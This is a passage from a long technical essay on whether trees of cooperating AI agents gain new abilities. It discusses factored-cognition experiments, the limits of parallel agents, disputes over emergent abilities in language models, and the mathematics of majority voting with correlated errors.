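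The game also tested selection on a small scale. Ought had expected that, with clear rules and feedback, players trying to win would find good ways of splitting questions. Players did develop some interesting tactics, but many suited only album reviews and the game's own rules, so Ought decided to have its staff devise strategies instead. Occasional play by volunteers is a weak form of selection compared with reinforcement learning, and a trained model might do better. Still, the experience counts against the idea that an incentive to win automatically produces skill at delegating.

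In Ought's last and most favourable result (Ought, 2020), people did no better than chance at telling true claims from false ones when they had no breakdown of the argument, but did better than chance with trees one or two levels deep. A deeper tree also contains more of the argument, so the extra information may explain some of the gain. Wei Dai, commenting on Owain Evans's *Update on Ought's experiments on factored evaluation of arguments*, found the experiments inconclusive and asked what had happened to the promised follow-ups.

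The research group EleutherAI tested GPT-3, an early language model, on nested arithmetic. With three levels of brackets, the model got 1.6 per cent of problems right when it answered directly and 17.2 per cent when it worked in steps. With one level, the figures were 15.4 and 66.4 per cent. Working in steps helped at every depth, although errors accumulated as the depth grew. But each step was a small sum of a kind the model could often do anyway, so the improvement seems to come from combining abilities it already had.

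None of these experiments tested the point on which Christiano and Yudkowsky disagree. One person with enough time can answer an SAT question or read an album review, so even a perfect score would have shown only that a tree can do what one of its members can do alone.

### Faster or cleverer

In *Can a Million AI Agents Create Superintelligence?*, the futurist Ramez Naam (2026) uses data on AI agents to argue that running more of them in parallel mainly solves problems faster. He finds that the gains in intelligence, by which he means the ability to solve harder problems, shrink very quickly as agents are added and may stop altogether. Forecasts of an intelligence explosion, in which AI systems improve AI at an ever faster rate, assume much larger gains.

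Naam cites figures from an earlier essay that token use per researcher at OpenAI grew 124-fold while experiments per researcher grew by only 60 per cent. This is weak evidence about trees, since a shortage of chips for running experiments could produce the same ratio. Naam admits that he has less data than he would like, but his charts extend the measured curves to a billion agents. He grants that better ways of dividing problems could change those curves.

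In *Import AI 475*, Clark (2026) reports a milder estimate by the philosopher Toby Ord. A swarm of four agents needed about twice as many tokens in total as a single agent to reach the same performance. Each of the four used half as many as the single agent, so the swarm could in theory finish in half the time. Ord estimates that multiplying the number of agents by ten is worth as much as giving one agent three to five times as many tokens. If that held at every scale, a million agents would match one agent with about 700 to 16,000 times as many tokens. That is far less than a million times, but the gain would keep growing as agents were added, and Clark reports that it may be large enough to make an intelligence explosion more likely.

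Speed and ability are also harder to separate than Naam's summary implies. Noah Smith's introduction to the essay mentions that OpenAI solved the Navier–Stokes problem, a question about the equations of fluid flow. Many people credit the solution to a large swarm of agents. *Why would you ruin your career?* (Live Science, September 2026) reported that about 10,000 agents found it in 88 hours. If all of them worked throughout, one agent would have needed about a century to do the same amount of work. Calling this a gain in speed assumes that a single agent could work that long without losing track of the problem, and nobody has shown that. But nobody can say how much the swarm contributed without a comparison at matched compute. The mathematician Tristan Buckmaster also says that OpenAI took up the method after hearing of Buckmaster's unpublished work, which OpenAI denies having seen.

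More direct comparisons give conflicting results. Epoch AI's *Why future AI agents will be trained to work together* cites a multi-agent system that beat a single agent by 90 per cent on one company's internal test, though such a system can use far more tokens. Lin (2026) found in *Do More Agents Help?* that at most one of six multi-agent systems beat a matched single agent. But Park, Kontonis and colleagues (2026) report in *Scaling Discovery through Test-Time Communication* that a team reliably solved a task that no single agent could.

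### Work that has to wait

Adding more people can't speed up some kinds of work. In *Even after R&D is automated, parallelization constraints could delay a technological singularity*, a report for the research organisation Epoch AI, the economist Phil Trammell (2026) imagines trying to double a robot factory's productivity within ten minutes. Extra engineers wouldn't make this possible, because someone has to find an improvement, install it and test it, probably several times over. AI research is constrained in the same way. Some computations in a training run need the results of earlier ones, so more chips allow more runs at once without shortening any of them.

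Gene Amdahl's 1967 formula shows how much extra workers can speed up a job. If a fraction σ of the job has to happen in sequence and *N* workers share the rest perfectly, the job speeds up by a factor of 1 ÷ (σ + (1 − σ)/*N*), which can never exceed 1/σ. *Why Adding More AI Agents Makes Your Team Slower* calculates that the limit is 20 when 5 per cent of the job is in sequence. Ten workers then finish about 7 times as fast as one, and a hundred finish about 17 times as fast, but a million are barely faster than a thousand.

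The longest chain of dependent steps in a tree sets the minimum time it needs. If every Hugh in the ten-level tree can send out all ten questions together, the answer can arrive in ten days. If each question depends on the answer to the previous one, the same tree needs three million years, with only one Hugh thinking at any moment. The Portugal trip is in between, since the flight search can start immediately but the hotel search can't.

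Trammell's other limit is coordination. A million AI researchers are useful only if they plan different work, learn from one another's results and combine them, because repeating a discovery adds nothing. Copies of one model share biases, which makes this harder. Trammell suggests that one Einstein working alongside one Bohr might have advanced quantum mechanics faster than a hundred Einsteins.

Both limits can change. Trammell calls the tools that divide, coordinate and recombine work "parallelization technology", and argues that the pace of research is limited by either this technology or the amount of research effort, whichever is scarcer. If the technology improves as fast as the effort grows, an intelligence explosion can happen as standard economic models predict. If it improves more slowly, but still faster than technology in general, the explosion comes later. If it improves only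 fast enough to sustain ordinary growth, automating research may raise the growth rate without causing an explosion. Trammell still thinks a technological explosion is probable, but says that researchers have barely studied the quantity that determines its timing.

These limits support the sceptical view less than they seem to, because they restrict how soon a tree can finish, not what it can eventually work out. A lone agent has to go through the same sequential steps. Yudkowsky's objection is instead about how much a single mind must hold at once, and more time doesn't remove that bottleneck if every worker has to stop after a day.

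### What would embarrass each side

A fair test of Yudkowsky's example needs workers who lack a concept, can't acquire it in the time they have, and receive no ready-made procedure from outside. Language models could serve as these workers if developers kept calculus out of the training data and erased each copy's memory after a fixed number of steps. Suppose a large tree of such copies produced a working method that depends on calculus, in steps that the copies could explain and check. Yudkowsky would then have to accept that this kind of understanding can be divided into short pieces. The result would count against Christiano's view if the trees stopped improving well before they produced such a method, however many copies joined, while one copy with an unbroken memory and the same total computation succeeded. If that copy also failed, the model may have been too weak for the test.

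Trammell has proposed an experiment that is a suitable starting point for testing Naam's argument. Researchers would give larger and larger groups of agents the same problem, such as training a small language model more efficiently, and measure their progress over a fixed period. Naam could attribute any gain to speed, so the test also needs a single agent that can keep working until it has used as many tokens as the whole group. Naam would be wrong if larger groups kept solving more of the problems on which the single agent had stopped making progress. If the single agent eventually solved everything the groups did, the groups would have saved time but shown no new abilities.

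## The view that most talk of emergence in AI names no real change in the system

AI researchers have usually looked for new abilities by plotting test scores against model size and watching for a sudden rise. Sceptics of a different kind from Yudkowsky and Naam think that most of these rises, and most of the talk of emergence they inspired, correspond to no known change inside the system. Some attribute the rises to the way researchers score answers. Krakauer, Krakauer and Mitchell go further and say that a graph of scores is the wrong place to look, whatever its shape.

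### How the word entered AI

The usual meaning of emergence in AI comes from Wei, Tay and colleagues (2022), who wrote in *Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models* that an ability is emergent if smaller models lack it and larger ones have it. They took the idea from Anderson's essay and added that nobody could have predicted such an ability by extrapolating from the smaller models. *Emergence* (2025) reports that their paper was cited more than 5,500 times within four years.

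The best-known example is three-digit addition. The survey *Emergent Abilities in Large Language Models* (Berti, Giorgi and Kasneci, 2025) reports that a model with 6 billion parameters (the adjustable numbers in a network) got about 1 per cent of sums right, one with 13 billion got 8 per cent, and one with 175 billion got 80 per cent. Another example is a test of word meaning on which even the largest version of GPT-3 did no better than guessing. GPT-3's developers suspected that the architecture or the training method was the cause. Google's PaLM, which had a similar design and 540 billion parameters, later passed the test.

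These models are long obsolete, but the definition is still in use. Wei and colleagues compared a small system with a large one, whereas Anderson and Bedau had compared a whole with its parts. By Wei and colleagues' definition, a process tree would have an emergent ability if trees of a thousand processes could do something that trees of ten could not, even if one process could do it alone.

### How steady improvement can look like a jump

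In *Are Emergent Abilities of Large Language Models a Mirage?*, Schaeffer, Miranda and Koyejo (2023) argued that many of the jumps came from the scoring. Suppose a model gets each digit of an answer right with probability *p*, and that its errors are independent. Its chance of getting all *L* digits right is then *p* multiplied by itself *L* times, or *p*ᴸ. For a ten-digit answer, this gives:

| Accuracy per digit | Chance that all ten digits are right |
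|---|---|
| 50% | 0.1% |
| 60% | 0.6% |
| 70% | 2.8% |
| 80% | 10.7% |
| 90% | 34.9% |
| 99% | 90.4% |

The first column rises steadily, while the second stays near zero and then rises sharply. On a test with a hundred questions, a model with a 0.1 per cent chance of answering each question correctly will probably score zero and look as if it can't add.

Applying the same formula in reverse to the historical scores gives an estimate of accuracy per digit. A sum of two three-digit numbers has at most four digits, so scores of 1, 8 and 80 per cent correspond to accuracies per digit of about 32, 53 and 95 per cent. Going from 6 to 13 billion parameters is slightly more than one doubling, and from 13 to 175 billion is nearly four, so accuracy per digit rose by about 19 percentage points per doubling at first and about 11 afterwards. On this rough estimate, improvement was slowing just when the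 ability seemed to appear suddenly. The estimate is rough because carrying links the digits, so errors aren't really independent.

Schaeffer and colleagues tested their explanation on models of the GPT-3 family, using two-digit multiplication and four-digit addition. When they rescored the same answers by how many tokens were wrong, the jump became a smooth improvement. When they asked many more questions, even the smallest models beat chance under the original all-or-nothing score. They also examined claims of emergence from BIG-Bench, a collection of more than 200 tests, and found that over 92 per cent appeared under just two scoring rules, neither of which gives partial credit. Finally, they created a jump on purpose by taking networks that got gradually better at reconstructing pictures as their size increased, and counting only pictures with an error below a chosen cutoff. This made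 the ability seem to appear suddenly.

Schaeffer told Stanford's institute for human-centred AI (HAI) that there was no evidence of a whole greater than the sum of its parts. The paper is more cautious, saying that some claimed abilities appear to be mirages but that language models may have others that are real.

The arithmetic applies to process trees. Suppose a trip plan is useless unless all ten of its subtasks succeed, and each subtask is a leaf of the tree. If training raises the reliability of each leaf from 80 to 95 per cent, the plan's chance of success rises from about 11 to 60 per cent. A developer who watched only the root would see an ability appear, but accumulated competence is enough to explain the jump, since each leaf only became better at what it already did.

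### The replies

Jason Wei replied in *Common arguments regarding emergent abilities* that people who ask for 15 + 23 want 38, so credit for near misses is irrelevant. Wei also noted that nobody had used the smoother scores to predict when a jump would come, and that some jumps remain even with partial credit, such as one in transliterating phonetic symbols. Berti and colleagues add that counting wrong tokens is a poor measure of arithmetic, since an answer of 2724 instead of 9724 may have only one wrong token but is off by 7,000.

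Users do need exact answers, as the reply says, but that doesn't show that anything new happened inside the model. A bridge is useless until its last metre is built, even though that metre is no different from the others.

Jumps that remain under smoother scoring are harder to dismiss. *Understanding Emergent Abilities of Language Models from the Loss Perspective* (2024) tracked three models, with 1.5, 6 and 32 billion parameters, during training. On two collections of exam questions, performance stayed near chance until the models' error in predicting text fell below a threshold, and then improved quickly. The threshold remained when the researchers scored the probability a model assigned to the right answer.

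In *Random Scaling of Emergent Capabilities*, Zhao, Qin and colleagues (2025) offer a way to reconcile the two sides. They trained hundreds of small models at each size, changing only the random seed, which fixes details such as the network's starting values. They trained the models to add numbers of up to 35 digits, then tested them on 40-digit numbers. At many sizes the results fell into two clusters, models that had learned to handle longer numbers and models that had not. The share of successful models grew gradually with size. Researchers usually train only one model at each size, so whether their graph shows a jump or a gentle slope may depend on luck.

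The two clusters remained under a continuous score. So the jump can be real for a single model even though the chance of success changes smoothly across the population. The population also changed abruptly in one respect, when successful models first appeared at three layers in depth, or two attention heads per layer in width, well before most models succeeded. Berti and colleagues also describe Sun and Wang's analysis of 12 benchmarks and several thousand published models, which found gradual and sometimes wavy trends but no sharp transition. This is roughly what we would expect for a large and mixed population if Zhao's account is right.

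In *Emergent Capabilities Arise Randomly from Learning Sparse Attention Patterns*, Baherwani, Chen and colleagues (2026) studied what changes inside a model when an ability suddenly appears. They used models of five sizes, with ten random seeds each. One task was to continue a sequence that had appeared earlier in the text. A language model has many attention heads, components that determine which earlier tokens it draws on. Just as the ability appeared, several heads went from spreading their attention almost evenly to following precise patterns. One head attended to the previous token, and another helped copy what had followed the current token earlier in the text.

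The team then imposed the attention patterns of up to 16 heads on the version of the model saved just before the ability appeared. That earlier version could now do most of what the later one did. This is much better evidence of a real change than any curve, because it identifies the change and shows that making it produces the ability. But the ability is modest, and the largest of these models had only 410 million parameters.

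*Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) still treats the suddenness of emergent abilities as contested. Evidence since 2024 suggests that both sides were partly right. All-or-nothing scoring does create false jumps, but some models also change abruptly inside.

### A shorter description that still predicts

Krakauer and colleagues say that a system shows emergence when it reorganises so that a new and usually shorter description can predict its behaviour. This need not happen suddenly, and the shape of the curve is not their main concern. In their example of a fluid, molecular dynamics needs the position and momentum of every molecule, but fluid dynamics needs only a few bulk quantities, such as total mass and pressure. Replacing the many quantities with the few is called coarse-graining. The bulk quantities "screen off" the molecules, which means that someone who knows the bulk quantities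 can predict the flow without tracking each molecule.

They propose five conditions, and think the word usually applies when at least some of them hold:

1. Scaling: adding more components of the same general kind produces a new internal organisation that has a simple description.
2. Criticality: the system changes rapidly as some quantity passes a threshold, as water does when it freezes, and the new organisation needs a new description.
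3. Compression: the system forms compressed representations inside itself and uses them to work more accurately or efficiently.
4. Novel bases: the system discovers new basic elements, a kind of internal alphabet, in which it can encode the regularities it meets.
5. Generalisation: abilities that the system acquired on one task help it to solve different ones.

A surprising curve doesn't automatically satisfy any of these. For example, some researchers proposed "double descent" as a case of emergence. In double descent, a network's error on new data falls, rises and then falls again as the network grows. Krakauer and colleagues reject this example because simple linear regression can show the same pattern. They find the case for emergence more persuasive when a change in performance coincides with a change in how the network encodes its input.

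They also separate two kinds of system. In a "knowledge-out" system, simple and nearly identical parts follow simple rules and produce complex structure. A quartz crystal generates a voltage under pressure, although nobody designed or selected its atoms for that purpose. Anderson's molecules and Conway's gliders seem to belong here too. In a "knowledge-in" system, such as a brain, an economy or a language model, the structure comes from a complex environment, and adaptation adjusts the parts individually. A language model is trained on an enormous amount of text, so it may have learned an impressive ability piece by piece from that text.

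Emergence is still possible in knowledge-in systems, but anyone claiming it has to describe both how the parts behave and what the whole system does as a result. A scientist can do this for a flock of birds by naming the local rules (keep apart, match direction, stay close) and the collective result, that the whole flock steers around an obstacle. People who claim emergence in language models often report only the collective result.

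Krakauer and colleagues conclude that behaviour alone cannot establish emergence in a trained system. Two networks could get the same score even if one has stored a huge number of cases and shortcuts and the other has found a short rule that covers them all. On questions that resemble the training data, nobody could tell the networks apart from their answers. A sudden improvement wouldn't establish emergence either, since a program missing its final control loop also starts working all at once when a programmer adds it.

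This argument is strongest for familiar questions. A system that relies on stored cases will fail once problems differ enough from those cases, so success on unfamiliar problems is some evidence of how the system works internally. Their fifth condition relies on that. Behavioural tests of transfer need careful design because it is hard to know what a model has already seen.

Their candidate for emergence through compression is OthelloGPT, a small language model that researchers trained only on sequences of legal moves in the board game Othello, with no picture of the board or list of the rules. The researchers found an encoding of the state of the board inside the network. Many orders of play lead to the same position, and the position determines which moves are legal, so the state of the board is the kind of short summary that fits the definition.

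The case has two weaknesses. The internal model may not be compact, because a later study described it as a large "bag of heuristics", meaning many separate rules of thumb. There is also only weak evidence that the network uses the encoding to choose its moves. Krakauer and colleagues acknowledge both points. Baherwani and colleagues provided stronger causal evidence, because they changed the attention patterns and the behaviour changed accordingly.

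Berti and colleagues adopt this standard in their survey and say that most of the 137 abilities Wei and colleagues catalogued remain untested against it. So in most cases nobody has shown whether a reorganisation occurred inside the model, which is a narrower claim than sceptics sometimes make.

### Capability and intelligence

Even a genuine emergent capability wouldn't amount to intelligence in the sense that Krakauer and colleagues defend. They reserve that word for doing "more with less", and their slogan for it is "less is more", in contrast to Anderson's "more is different". For example, the inverse square law is one compact idea that, by analogy, covers gravity, electric force and sound. They distinguish this from doing "more with more", where each new problem needs another special method.

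One example from Krakauer and colleagues (2025) compares people with monkeys. Both can learn by trial and error which symbols go together when the pairings depend on a hidden context, and both develop a similar pattern of brain activity as they do. But a person who hears an explanation can form that pattern in minutes. The researchers wrote that nobody had shown this effect of instruction in a language model, and that such models had at best emergent capabilities.

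The philosopher Daniel Kilov replies in *Emergence is Overrated* (2026) that this standard would exclude most human thought. In a classic experiment, participants read about a general who captured a fortress by sending small groups along different roads. They were then asked how to destroy a tumour with rays without harming the tissue around it. The solution is likewise to aim several weak rays at the tumour from different directions. In one version, only 3 of 15 participants found it when nobody mentioned that the story was relevant. Human expertise is also narrow. Radiologists are no better than other people at finding Waldo in a crowded picture. Garry Kasparov beat one opponent 4–0 at ordinary chess but only drew 3–3 with him a month later, when both had computers to calculate tactics.

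Kilov thinks human experts become more capable mostly by collecting thousands of specialised patterns. If that counts as intelligence, so should an "archipelago of experts", a vast set of specialised modules with no unifying ideas. A process tree with a thousand specialist leaves would be close to such an archipelago.

The evidence shows that people seldom transfer ideas without help, but it also supports Krakauer and colleagues on instruction. When experimenters told participants to use the general's story, all of them solved the tumour problem in one experiment, and 76 per cent found at least part of the solution in another. This one-sentence instruction accounted for most of the improvement. The archipelago also omits the step of choosing which expert a new problem needs, which happens at the root in a tree.

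### The Riemann hypothesis as a test

A mathematical result from 2026 challenges the demand for economy. On 20 November, Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, released a proof of the Riemann hypothesis, an 1859 conjecture about how the prime numbers are distributed. Alpöge found it with the company's model Claude. *Alpöge/Claude proof of the Generalized Riemann Hypothesis* (Rubinstein 2026) reports that the proof is about 17 million lines of Lean, a language in which a computer can verify every step, and that it passed every check.

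This looks at first like achieving more by using more. *A claimed proof of the Riemann Hypothesis, checked in Lean* (Torres, 2026) reports that written versions ran to over 250,000 pages, and that the checks establish the theorem without explaining it. The computer scientist Scott Aaronson expects that distilling the ideas will take years. But only five days later, Luke Sernau and colleagues at Anthropic, again with Claude, posted a proof of the same theorems in about 76,000 lines, less than a two-hundredth of the length of the first version. The shorter proof is still hard for people to follow. Rubinstein's own guide for human readers was 265 pages long on 22 November and relied on thirteen statements that it did not prove.

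The proof does better on transfer. It also covers the generalised hypothesis for Dirichlet L-functions, a large family of related functions. Its central idea adapts Stepanov's method for a similar problem in function fields, where polynomials take the place of whole numbers. That method relies on a kind of repetition that has no obvious counterpart among whole numbers, and Claude suggested how far to extend a construction that imitates it. Adapting an idea to a new field is what Krakauer and colleagues mean by analogy. But Alpöge had guided the work towards that analogy, so the proof is evidence about a mathematician and a model working together.

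The demand for economy concerns how a system works inside, and the length of a proof is a poor guide to that. A demand for short proofs would measure only style, since a long proof is just as valid as an elegant one. No one could find a proof of this size by trying lines at random, any more than Simon's burglar could open a sound safe, so something in the collaboration narrowed the search enormously. It could have been a few deep ideas or a vast stock of specialised tricks of the sort Kilov describes, and we can't tell which from the finished proof.

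The result does count against treating a lack of economy as a sign of weakness. Krakauer and colleagues expected language models to be very useful on problems that need brute force, but their comparison with calculators gives little reason to expect that such a model could help prove the most famous conjecture in mathematics. Their standard measures how much a system uses for each solution and how readily it can reuse what it has learned, rather than how powerful it is. To judge what a tree can achieve, one should look first at its capabilities. Its running cost and its handling of unfamiliar tasks depend more on economy and transfer.

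### What the standard asks of a process tree

Under this standard, a tree must have a short description of the whole that ignores what the leaves are doing. Suppose a trained travel tree comes to organise every trip around the number of nights in each city and the money left. An observer who knew only these could predict which process the root would start next and how the plan would change if a fare rose, regardless of which websites the flight process had searched.

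This test is too easy to pass on its own. Krakauer and colleagues note that all engineered systems have to screen off irrelevant detail. In a recursive language-model system, a parent process usually receives only the answer its child returns, so the programmer has screened off the lower-level detail before any training begins. Majority voting also passes. If five independent processes each look up a fare with 80 per cent accuracy, those two numbers are enough to predict that the majority will be right about 94 per cent of the time. That description is short, but it captures only an increase in reliability.

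A tree is also a knowledge-in system twice over, because its models learned from human text before selection began to shape their delegation. That text includes many travel plans that start with the number of nights in each city. A summary that the tree uses after selection is therefore new only if the tree did not use it before selection.

Researchers could check this by adapting the method of Baherwani and colleagues. They could give the trained tree's allocation of nights to the same tree before training. If the untrained tree then planned nearly as well, the allocation would be a compact cause of the improvement. They should also give the allocation to a single process with the same total computation. If that process did just as well, the gain would come from a good idea that any process could use. If only the tree could use it, the tree's organisation would account for some of the gain,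 and measures of synergy could help to estimate how much.

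## Does depth strengthen or wash out the answers of the parts?

A majority vote among several processes can be more reliable than any one of them, and a tree can repeat this at each layer by taking a majority of the majorities below it. If every layer removed some of the remaining error, enough layers would turn very weak processes into a nearly perfect one. But every layer also adds messages that a process can garble or misread, and copies of one model tend to make the same mistakes, which a vote can't correct.

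In *Phase Transition for Budgeted Multi-Agent Synergy*, Liu, Kong and Pei (2026) worked out when voting strengthens the answers of the parts. In their deliberately simple tree, every leaf answers the same yes-or-no question slightly better than chance. Every other node passes up the majority vote of its *b* children, and the root's majority is the final answer.

### Why a large system needs layers

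Layers let a tree draw on more leaves than fit in one model's context window. If the window holds *W* tokens and each message takes *m*, a node can read at most *W*/*m* messages. With a window of 32,000 tokens and messages of 1,000, a root that reads the leaves directly can use only 32, however large the budget. The limit applies to each node separately, so two layers can draw on 1,024 leaves and three layers on 32,768. Without the limit, the root would not need layers. Liu and colleagues prove that a root that sees every leaf's message can do at least as well as one that sees only summaries, because it could write the summaries itself.

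Agents sometimes work out for themselves how to combine what they know. In an experiment in *Recursive Collective Intelligence* (2026), four identical agents had to pool scattered facts. Each could read one message or give its right to read to another agent. With no further limit, in about a third of cases one agent collected enough reading rights to see every fact, and it then answered as well as a single agent given all the facts. When the researchers capped the rights so that no agent could see every fact, the agents built relays instead, mostly trees with two levels.

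### The gain from one layer

The calculation is easiest using a leaf's bias, *u* = 2*p* − 1, where *p* is the probability that the leaf is right. The bias is 0 for a coin toss, 0.10 for a leaf that is right 55 per cent of the time, and 1 for a leaf that is always right.

If three children make independent errors and each is right with probability *p*, their majority is right with probability *p*³ + 3*p*²(1 − *p*), the chance that all three or exactly two are right. If each child's bias is *u* = 2*p* − 1, the majority's bias is (3*u* − *u*³)/2. When *u* is small, the cubed term hardly matters, so the vote multiplies a weak bias by about 1.5. For example, three children that are each right 55 per cent of the time give a majority that is right about 57.5 per cent of the time.

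Suppose a parent misreads a fraction ε of its children's votes, taking yes for no or no for yes. This multiplies each child's bias by γ = 1 − 2ε, the fidelity of the messages. A fidelity of 0.9 means one vote in twenty arrives reversed.

The last ingredient is the shared-error correlation, ρ. Liu and colleagues assume that with probability ρ the children all cast one common vote, and that otherwise they vote independently. A unanimous vote of that kind carries no more information than a single child's, so the majority multiplies the bias by 1 instead of 1.5. Averaging the two cases and allowing for message loss gives the gain per layer for a weak signal:

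α = γ × (ρ + (1 − ρ) × 1.5)

If α is 1 or less, the tree's accuracy falls towards 50 per cent as the tree gets deeper, however accurate the leaves are. If α is greater than 1 and the leaves are better than chance, the tree's accuracy approaches a fixed level above 50 per cent that doesn't depend on how accurate the leaves are.

### Two trees that differ only in their shared errors

If γ is 0.9 in both trees, the gain is 0.9 × 1.4 = 1.26 when ρ = 0.2 and 0.9 × 1.1 = 0.99 when ρ = 0.8. The table shows how accuracy changes through each tree, starting from a leaf that is right 55 per cent of the time and using the full formula with its cubed term. It also includes an ideal tree for comparison.

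| Layers | Leaves | Ideal tree (γ = 1, ρ = 0) | γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.2 | γ = 0.9, ρ = 0.8 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 1 | 55.0% | 55.0% | 55.0% |
| 1 | 3 | 57.5% | 56.3% | 54.9% |
| 3 | 27 | 66.4% | 59.9% | 54.8% |
| 5 | 243 | 82.9% | 65.3% | 54.7% |
| 10 | 59,049 | 100.0% | 86.8% | 54.5% |
| 15 | 14 million | 100.0% | 96.7% | 54.3% |

The accuracy of the tree with little shared error levels off at 97.2 per cent, where misread messages add as many errors at each layer as the vote corrects. If its leaves were right 99 per cent of the time, adding layers would lower its accuracy. The other tree uses 59,049 leaves, and its answer is slightly less reliable than a single leaf's.

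With γ at 0.9, the boundary between growth and decay lies at a correlation of about 0.78. This boundary is sharp only for a tree with unlimited layers. A ten-layer tree just above it would look much like one just below it. The right-hand tree's accuracy falls so slowly that it would still be right 51.8 per cent of the time after a hundred layers.

Real trees also tend to be wide and shallow, and width moves the boundary. With five children per node, the 1.5 in the formula becomes 1.875, which raises the failing tree's gain from 0.99 to 1.06. For wide nodes, this factor grows roughly with the square root of *b*. A bigger context window allows wider nodes, so the tree needs fewer layers and each layer amplifies more.

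In a chain, each process only passes on the answer it receives, so there is no voting to make up for the accuracy lost at each handoff. At the same fidelity, ten handoffs reduce an accuracy of 55 per cent to 51.7 per cent.

### When one agent is the better buy

A tree that amplifies can still waste computation, because a single agent could have used the same amount to think for longer. Liu and colleagues assume that the single agent's bias, while small, grows as *B*^β, where *B* is the agent's budget and β its scaling exponent. The tree's bias grows as *N*^*s*, where *N* is the number of leaves and *s* is the organisation exponent, log α ÷ log *b*. For the tree with a gain of 1.26, *s* is about 0.21.

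In that tree, three layers with 27 leaves double a weak bias, since 1.26³ is almost exactly 2. If one agent with 27 times the computation would more than double its bias, then the single agent uses the computation better. During this phase of growth, the tree can outperform a single agent with the same computation only if *s* is greater than β. Even then, it needs a minimum token budget, because writing and reading messages also uses tokens.

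Liu and colleagues prove that *s* can never exceed one half for trees of this kind. Doubling a weak bias always takes at least four times as many leaves, so a tree can't overtake an agent whose β is one half or more. They don't estimate β for any real model. A model that makes good use of extra thinking time has a high β, which favours giving a single agent more time over building a tree. When the model stops benefiting from more time, β falls towards zero, and even a tree with a low *s* becomes worth considering.

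### How far real errors are shared

Liu and colleagues tested their threshold only in a simulation built on their assumptions. With five children per node and a fidelity of 0.6, simulated trees switched from growth to decay around the predicted correlation of 0.24. This result confirms the algebra, but the simulation involved no language models.

Other researchers have measured the correlation itself. In *Nine Judges, Two Effective Votes* (2026), nine models judged the same 1,000 items, and the average correlation (ρ) between two judges' errors was 0.39. By a standard formula, *n* ÷ (1 + (*n* − 1)ρ), the nine judges were worth only 2.2 independent votes. All nine were wrong on 51 of the items, whereas independent errors would have produced fewer than one such item. *Unanimously Bullish* (2026) reports a correlation of 0.96 among three models from different companies that made predictions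 about shares. Their majority vote was right 59.9 per cent of the time, about as often as one model alone, while independent voters would have reached 64.9 per cent.

In a tree with three children per node, a correlation of 0.39 is tolerable if parents misread fewer than about 12 votes in 100, but at 0.96 they can misread no more than one in 100. Better models may not help, since *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) found that the more accurate two models are, the more their errors coincide.

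The model also makes a generous assumption about shared errors. It decides afresh at every node whether the children vote as a block, so a mistake shared by one group can still be outvoted by the groups beside it. Under the formula, a tree with perfect messages would therefore approach 100 per cent accuracy at any correlation below 1. But copies of one model have the same blind spots in every branch. Suppose each leaf is right 65 per cent of the time on six of ten questions and 40 per cent of the time on the other four. Its average accuracy is still 55 per cent, and the correlation between two leaves is only 0.06. Yet as layers are added, the tree almost always gets the first six questions right and the other four wrong, so its accuracy approaches 60 per cent.

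Aksu (2026) proves in *Odds Law* that, in general, shared causes of error limit accuracy no matter how many votes are added, exactly when those causes can push the voters below chance. An average correlation is therefore not enough to predict what a deep tree will do. A developer would also need to know how often most of the leaves are wrong together.

### Trees that divide the work

In the tree for the Portugal trip, the flight and hotel processes answer different questions, so voting can't correct their mistakes. *Decomposition Buys Integrity, Not Yield* (He, 2026) models trees like this, where the leaves make separate findings and every node above them writes a summary. A finding reaches the root only if every summary along the way keeps it, so extra layers can lose findings but can't add any.

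To estimate the loss, He examined records of research agents at work. When a search returned a single result, the agent carried it into its next step 57 per cent of the time. After also allowing for instructions that subordinates misunderstand, He calculates that a two-tier tree keeps 54 per cent of what one agent reading everything would keep, and a four-tier tree keeps 15 per cent. These figures probably exaggerate the loss, because results that the agent was right to ignore count as lost. In He's account, the benefit of layers is that they protect the root. With 10,000 findings, a root above one intermediate tier reads about 100 summaries, so it has far fewer chances to absorb an error that it can't later forget.

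Anchan and Sen (2026), in *Attention Tax, Handoff Tax*, identify another benefit. A single agent becomes less accurate as its context fills up, while a fresh agent starts with a nearly empty one. This benefit has to be weighed against the loss at each handoff. On a bookkeeping task, they measured both effects and predicted that a relay of agents, each handling five transactions, would outperform a single agent when the task had more than about ten transactions. The relay did better at 20, 50 and 100 transactions, and its success rate was within nine percentage points of the prediction each time. They tested nothing shorter than 20, so the predicted threshold of about ten is unconfirmed.

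### A million moves without an error

Dividing the work loses accuracy and voting restores it, so an obvious design is to divide a task as finely as possible and vote on every piece. *Solving a Million-Step LLM Task with Zero Errors* (Meyerson, Paolo and colleagues, 2025) applies this design to the Towers of Hanoi. In this puzzle, a player moves a stack of disks from one peg to another, one disk at a time, and may never put a larger disk on a smaller one. With 20 disks, the shortest solution takes 1,048,575 moves. At the time, language models working alone rarely solved the puzzle with more than five or six disks, which take a few dozen moves.

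For each move, an ordinary program started new copies of gpt-4.1-mini, a small and cheap OpenAI model. Each copy saw the positions of the disks, the previous move and the strategy, and returned one move and the resulting positions. The program collected answers until one had three more votes than any other, then passed the winning positions to the next group of copies. It threw away any answer that was too long or in the wrong format, because the model's reasoning had often gone wrong in such answers. The system made all 1,048,575 moves correctly.

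The arithmetic shows why so small a lead was enough. If a copy is right with probability *p* and the wrong votes all go to one rival answer, the right answer wins a race to a lead of *k* with probability

1 ÷ (1 + ((1 − *p*)/*p*)^*k*)

The chance of a perfect run is this number raised to the power of the number of steps. If copies make one mistake in 100 moves, a run without votes would contain about 10,000 mistakes. With a lead of three, the run has a 34 per cent chance of being perfect, and with a lead of four, a 99 per cent chance. The model that Meyerson and colleagues chose made fewer mistakes than this, so a lead of three was enough.

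The total cost is roughly *c* × *s* × *k* ÷ (*v*(2*p* − 1)), where *c* is the cost of one answer, *s* now stands for the number of steps, and *v* is the share of answers that the program keeps. The lead *k* needs to grow only with the logarithm of *s*. If copies make one mistake in 100 moves and the whole run must have a 95 per cent chance of success, a million steps need a lead of four, and a billion steps need six. The task must be divided finely, because copies that made many moves at a time would rarely agree on the whole sequence. If each copy made 1,000 moves at a time, the cost would be more than ten thousand times higher by the same formulas.

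This was possible only because errors were nearly independent and the right move was the most popular answer at every step. When the researchers ran the model twice on 10,000 sampled positions, it never made a mistake on the same position both times. A few positions in the full run were harder, and one needed 18 rounds of voting.

The copies also didn't have to work out how to solve the puzzle, since every prompt contained the strategy. Meyerson and colleagues included it to separate carrying out a plan from having the insight behind it. They note that models often suggest the same strategy when asked, but the experiment didn't depend on that. The system didn't work out how to divide the task either, because the researchers had decided in advance that each step would be one move.

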